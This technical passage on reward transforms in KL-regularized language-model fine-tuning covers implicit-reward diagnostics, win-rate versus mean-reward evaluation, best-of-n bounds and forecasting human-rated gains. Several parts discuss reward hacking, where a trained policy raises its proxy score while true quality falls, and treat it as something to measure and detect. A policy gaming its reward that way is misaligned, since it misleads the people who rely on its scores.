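The formula that turns a target policy into a reward also works on a trained policy. At the optimum, the *implicit reward*, β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), equals the effective reward (the one that training optimized) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. You can calculate the implicit reward for a few dozen outputs to one prompt, using each output's total log-probability under the trained and reference models, and plot it against the raw score. The outputs should come from both models, because the trained model rarely produces the ones it has learned to avoid.

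For the squared-score policy at β = 2.2, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.74, −0.74 and 2.26. The gaps between them are 1 and 3, the same as between the squared scores 0, 1 and 4, so the squaring is visible in the plot. A wrong β would multiply both gaps by the same factor and leave the shape unchanged.

A straight line means that training optimized an affine version of the raw score. The slope is the factor by which the effective reward multiplies the gaps between raw scores, and the intercept has no meaning. A slope below 1 can also mean that training stopped early. Song and Zhu's models moved as if β were about three times its nominal value, which would appear as a slope of about one third. If the lines are straight but their slopes differ between prompts, the code probably rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

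A curve has the shape of the transform, provided that the penalty is the ordinary KL. Other objectives also bend the plot:

- The forward KL penalty produces a convex curve even when the reward is untransformed. By the formula in *EMA Policy Gradient*, π_ref(y)/π(y) then equals (λ − r(y))/β, so plotting that ratio against the raw score gives a falling straight line. For A, B and C at β = 1, the ratios are 2.35, 1.35 and 0.35.
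- Training for the best of k attempts gives a curve that is nearly flat at the bottom and has slope k at the top, as the equivalent reward in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* implies.
- A method that uses only ranks can give a different curve on each prompt. Plotting against the quantile reward instead, which is the same for either version of the score, should make the curves coincide if there are few ties.

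Scatter means that outputs with the same raw score have different implicit rewards, which can't happen at the optimum for any transform of that score. Either training hasn't reached the optimum or it optimized something else as well. If it hasn't reached the optimum, more training should shrink the scatter. If it optimized something else, colouring the points by length, format or reference probability can help show a pattern.

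### Mean reward, win rate and other measures

The equal-KL proof applies to any measure that is an average over outputs, so the best policy for that measure at a given KL is the tilt on the measure itself. A transformed run therefore has an advantage if the evaluation averages the transformed reward, just as the raw run has an advantage if it averages the raw reward. The table compares four tilts for A, B and C, all with a KL of 0.323. The win rate is against the reference policy, where the higher score wins and a tie counts as half a win.

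| Reward in the tilt | β | Mean raw score | Win rate | Chance of A, the worst output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.00 | 1.350 | 71.1% | 17.9% |
| r² | 2.20 | 1.332 | 69.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 − exp(−r) | 0.41 | 1.325 | 71.0% | 14.0% |
| Quantile, half credit for ties | 0.31 | 1.344 | 71.2% | 15.8% |

The flattened reward gives the lowest mean score but is best at avoiding A, so a developer who mainly wants to prevent bad outputs might reasonably choose it. Squaring does worse than the raw reward on all three measures, so it would need a different justification, such as evidence that C is worth four times as much as B.

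In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) evaluate training by both average reward and the probability of bad outputs. They note that transforms that penalize low rewards more heavily usually reduce average performance. Their method instead adds a second loss, which lowers the probability of low-reward outputs that a separate model has learned to find.

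One toy experiment trained a small model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which is short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. The proposed method made bad outputs much rarer than standard reinforcement learning did. Comparing mean rewards would have missed this difference, because all the methods reached nearly the same average. For larger outputs, the probability of bad outputs had to be estimated from samples. Because that probability was close to zero, the confidence intervals were bootstrapped, which doesn't require assuming a normal distribution.

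Mean raw reward depends on the score gaps, so an error in the gaps affects the evaluation as well as the training. Win rate depends only on ranks when the higher score always wins, so a transform can't change a given policy's win rate. But strong policies' win rates against the reference crowd together near 100%, and a stronger opponent separates them better. For example, Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons with the reference, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

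The training reward alone isn't enough to tell whether a transform changed the policy, even when the theory predicts no difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference policy k times with dividing β by k, which have the same optimum. The reward model's scores agreed, as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes this to the training path. An independent judge is therefore useful, and the KL-matched log-sigmoid experiments used two such judges.

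### Best-of-n under two measures

The choice of measure can reverse a theoretical conclusion. Huang and colleagues analysed best-of-n by expected true reward, assuming that the learned reward was close to the true one in mean squared error. They found it statistically suboptimal and proposed a more complicated version with a χ² penalty. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces both the measure and the assumption with ones that use only ranks.

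The paper evaluates a policy by its win rate against the reference, and a reward model by its pairwise error ε. This error is the average rate at which the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two reference outputs is better, counting half an error when only one of the rewards ties them. Multiplying a learned reward by a positive constant changes its squared error but not the outputs that best-of-n selects, so the paper argues that the error measure should not change under monotone transforms.

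Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate then falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = n / log(1/ε)

Here E_M is the total amount by which the comparison policy's probabilities exceed M times the reference's. The first term is the loss from reward hacking, and the second is the loss from drawing too few outputs. Suppose ε is 0.00001 and the comparison policy makes no output more than ten times as likely as the reference does. With 115 draws, the second term is zero and the first is about 0.013. With 1,150 draws, the first term would rise to 0.13.

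The paper also proves that no other way of choosing from sampled and scored outputs can improve on well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. The earlier conclusion relied on examples in which a small set of outputs has a very high true reward. Missing those outputs lowers mean reward a lot but loses few comparisons. For binary rewards, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and Huang and colleagues had already found best-of-n optimal in that case.

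Under win rate, the χ² version can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor than a quantilizer, a simpler alternative that samples from the top 1/M of outputs. Unlike best-of-n, the quantilizer doesn't become more open to reward hacking as the number of draws grows.

Neither analysis is wrong. The paper's case for win rate is that if all the evidence about a reward comes from comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. This argument is persuasive for chat, but much less so for a search in which one exceptional output is worth a thousand ordinary ones.

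### Forecasting the human-rated gain

What developers usually want to know is how much better people will find the outputs. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues published a method called PACE that forecasts this from a small set of outputs with repeated human ratings. Let Q be an output's human-rated quality and r the proxy score that training will optimize. For the raw-score tilt at a small KL divergence d, the gain in average quality is approximately

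A · √d + B · d

A and B are coefficients here and have nothing to do with the outputs of the same names. With averages taken under the reference policy, and with Z for the proxy score after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ_r,

A = √2 · Cov(Q, r) / σ_r

B = E[ (Q − E[Q]) · Z² ] − (2/3) · E[ (Q − E[Q]) · Z ] · E[ Z³ ]

The square root comes from two approximations. A weak tilt with strength t = 1/β raises average quality by about t · Cov(Q, r), and its KL divergence d is about t² · σ_r²/2. Solving the second approximation for t and substituting it into the first gives A · √d. The coefficient B corrects for curvature. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off, but this doesn't show that quality will eventually fall.

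To test the forecast, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the rated outputs in each dataset and predicted the gain on the other 70%. They repeated this over 50 random splits. In the first, third and fourth rows below, one person's ratings served as the proxy and other people's ratings as the measure of quality. The table gives errors and gains at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

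| Test | Average gain | Error using A and B | Error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

These errors are small, but the tests only reweighted a fixed set of outputs and trained no model. The forecast was less accurate in the paper's experiment with direct preference optimization, which used a second reward model in place of human raters and reweighted 32 outputs per prompt by the trained model's probability ratios. The forecast gain was 0.038, but the actual gain was 0.021. Choi and colleagues also checked the law mainly up to d = 0.10, which is a narrow range because best-of-2 already has a KL of about 0.19 when ties are rare.

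A can also be written as √2 times the standard deviation of Q times the correlation between Q and r. A positive affine transform of the proxy changes neither coefficient. Any other increasing transform can raise or lower the correlation, and A with it. If people rate the three outputs in the running example 0, 1 and 1.2, A is 0.73 with the raw scores, 0.77 with 1 − exp(−r) and 0.62 with r². The transform 1 − exp(−r) gives the highest A because it comes closest to matching how people's ratings level off.

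By the equal-KL proof, the best transform for human-rated quality replaces each score with the average human rating of outputs that have that score. If this average rises with the score, the transform is increasing. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to rated outputs, can estimate this transform. This justifies a transform better than a preference for a particular shape does, but it requires ratings in which the sizes of the differences are meaningful.

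Choi and colleagues also checked how sensitive the coefficients are to preprocessing. Clipping the most extreme 1% at each end hardly changed A, and the values before and after had a correlation of at least 0.999 across each dataset. After rank-normalizing, the correlation was only 0.18 for summaries, 0.52 for translations and 0.77 for stories. Part of that change may come from a change of units, if they also rank-normalized the human ratings.

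The law also gives the amount by which scatter in the implicit-reward plot reduces the gain in raw reward. Every trained policy that keeps all outputs possible is the tilt on its own implicit reward. At small KL, its gain in raw reward is therefore the best possible gain at that KL multiplied by the correlation between implicit reward and raw score across reference outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the policy gets about half the possible gain.

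### Warning signs

If a transformed run earns more *raw* reward than the raw run at the same KL, the raw run has usually trained poorly, because the proof rules out this result at the optimum. The raw run's gradients may have been tiny, or a few extreme scores may have dominated them. The transform may then help training, but rescaling the reward or training longer might help as much.

The last three rows of the table follow Choi and colleagues' guide to failed forecasts.

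| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The transformed run wins at equal β, but the curves coincide at equal KL | The transform acted only as a change of β |
| Both versions give almost the same policy | Scores are binary, or β is so small that both policies produce only top outputs |
| The implicit reward is flat above some score | Clipping, or a transform that levels off |
| The implicit reward curves upwards, but the code contains no transform | A forward KL penalty, possibly from the K3 estimator |
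| Among outputs with equal scores, rarer ones have higher implicit rewards | An entropy bonus, or a reward that includes the reference probability |
| Implicit reward varies with length at equal scores | A length term in the reward or the loss |
| Raw reward rises with KL while an independent judge's scores fall | Reward hacking |
| A and B change a lot between samples of rated outputs | Too few ratings, or raters who disagree |
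| A forecast fails on new data but works after recalibration | The new outputs or prompts differ from the rated ones |
| A few outputs carry most of the weight after tilting | The KL is too large for the local law |
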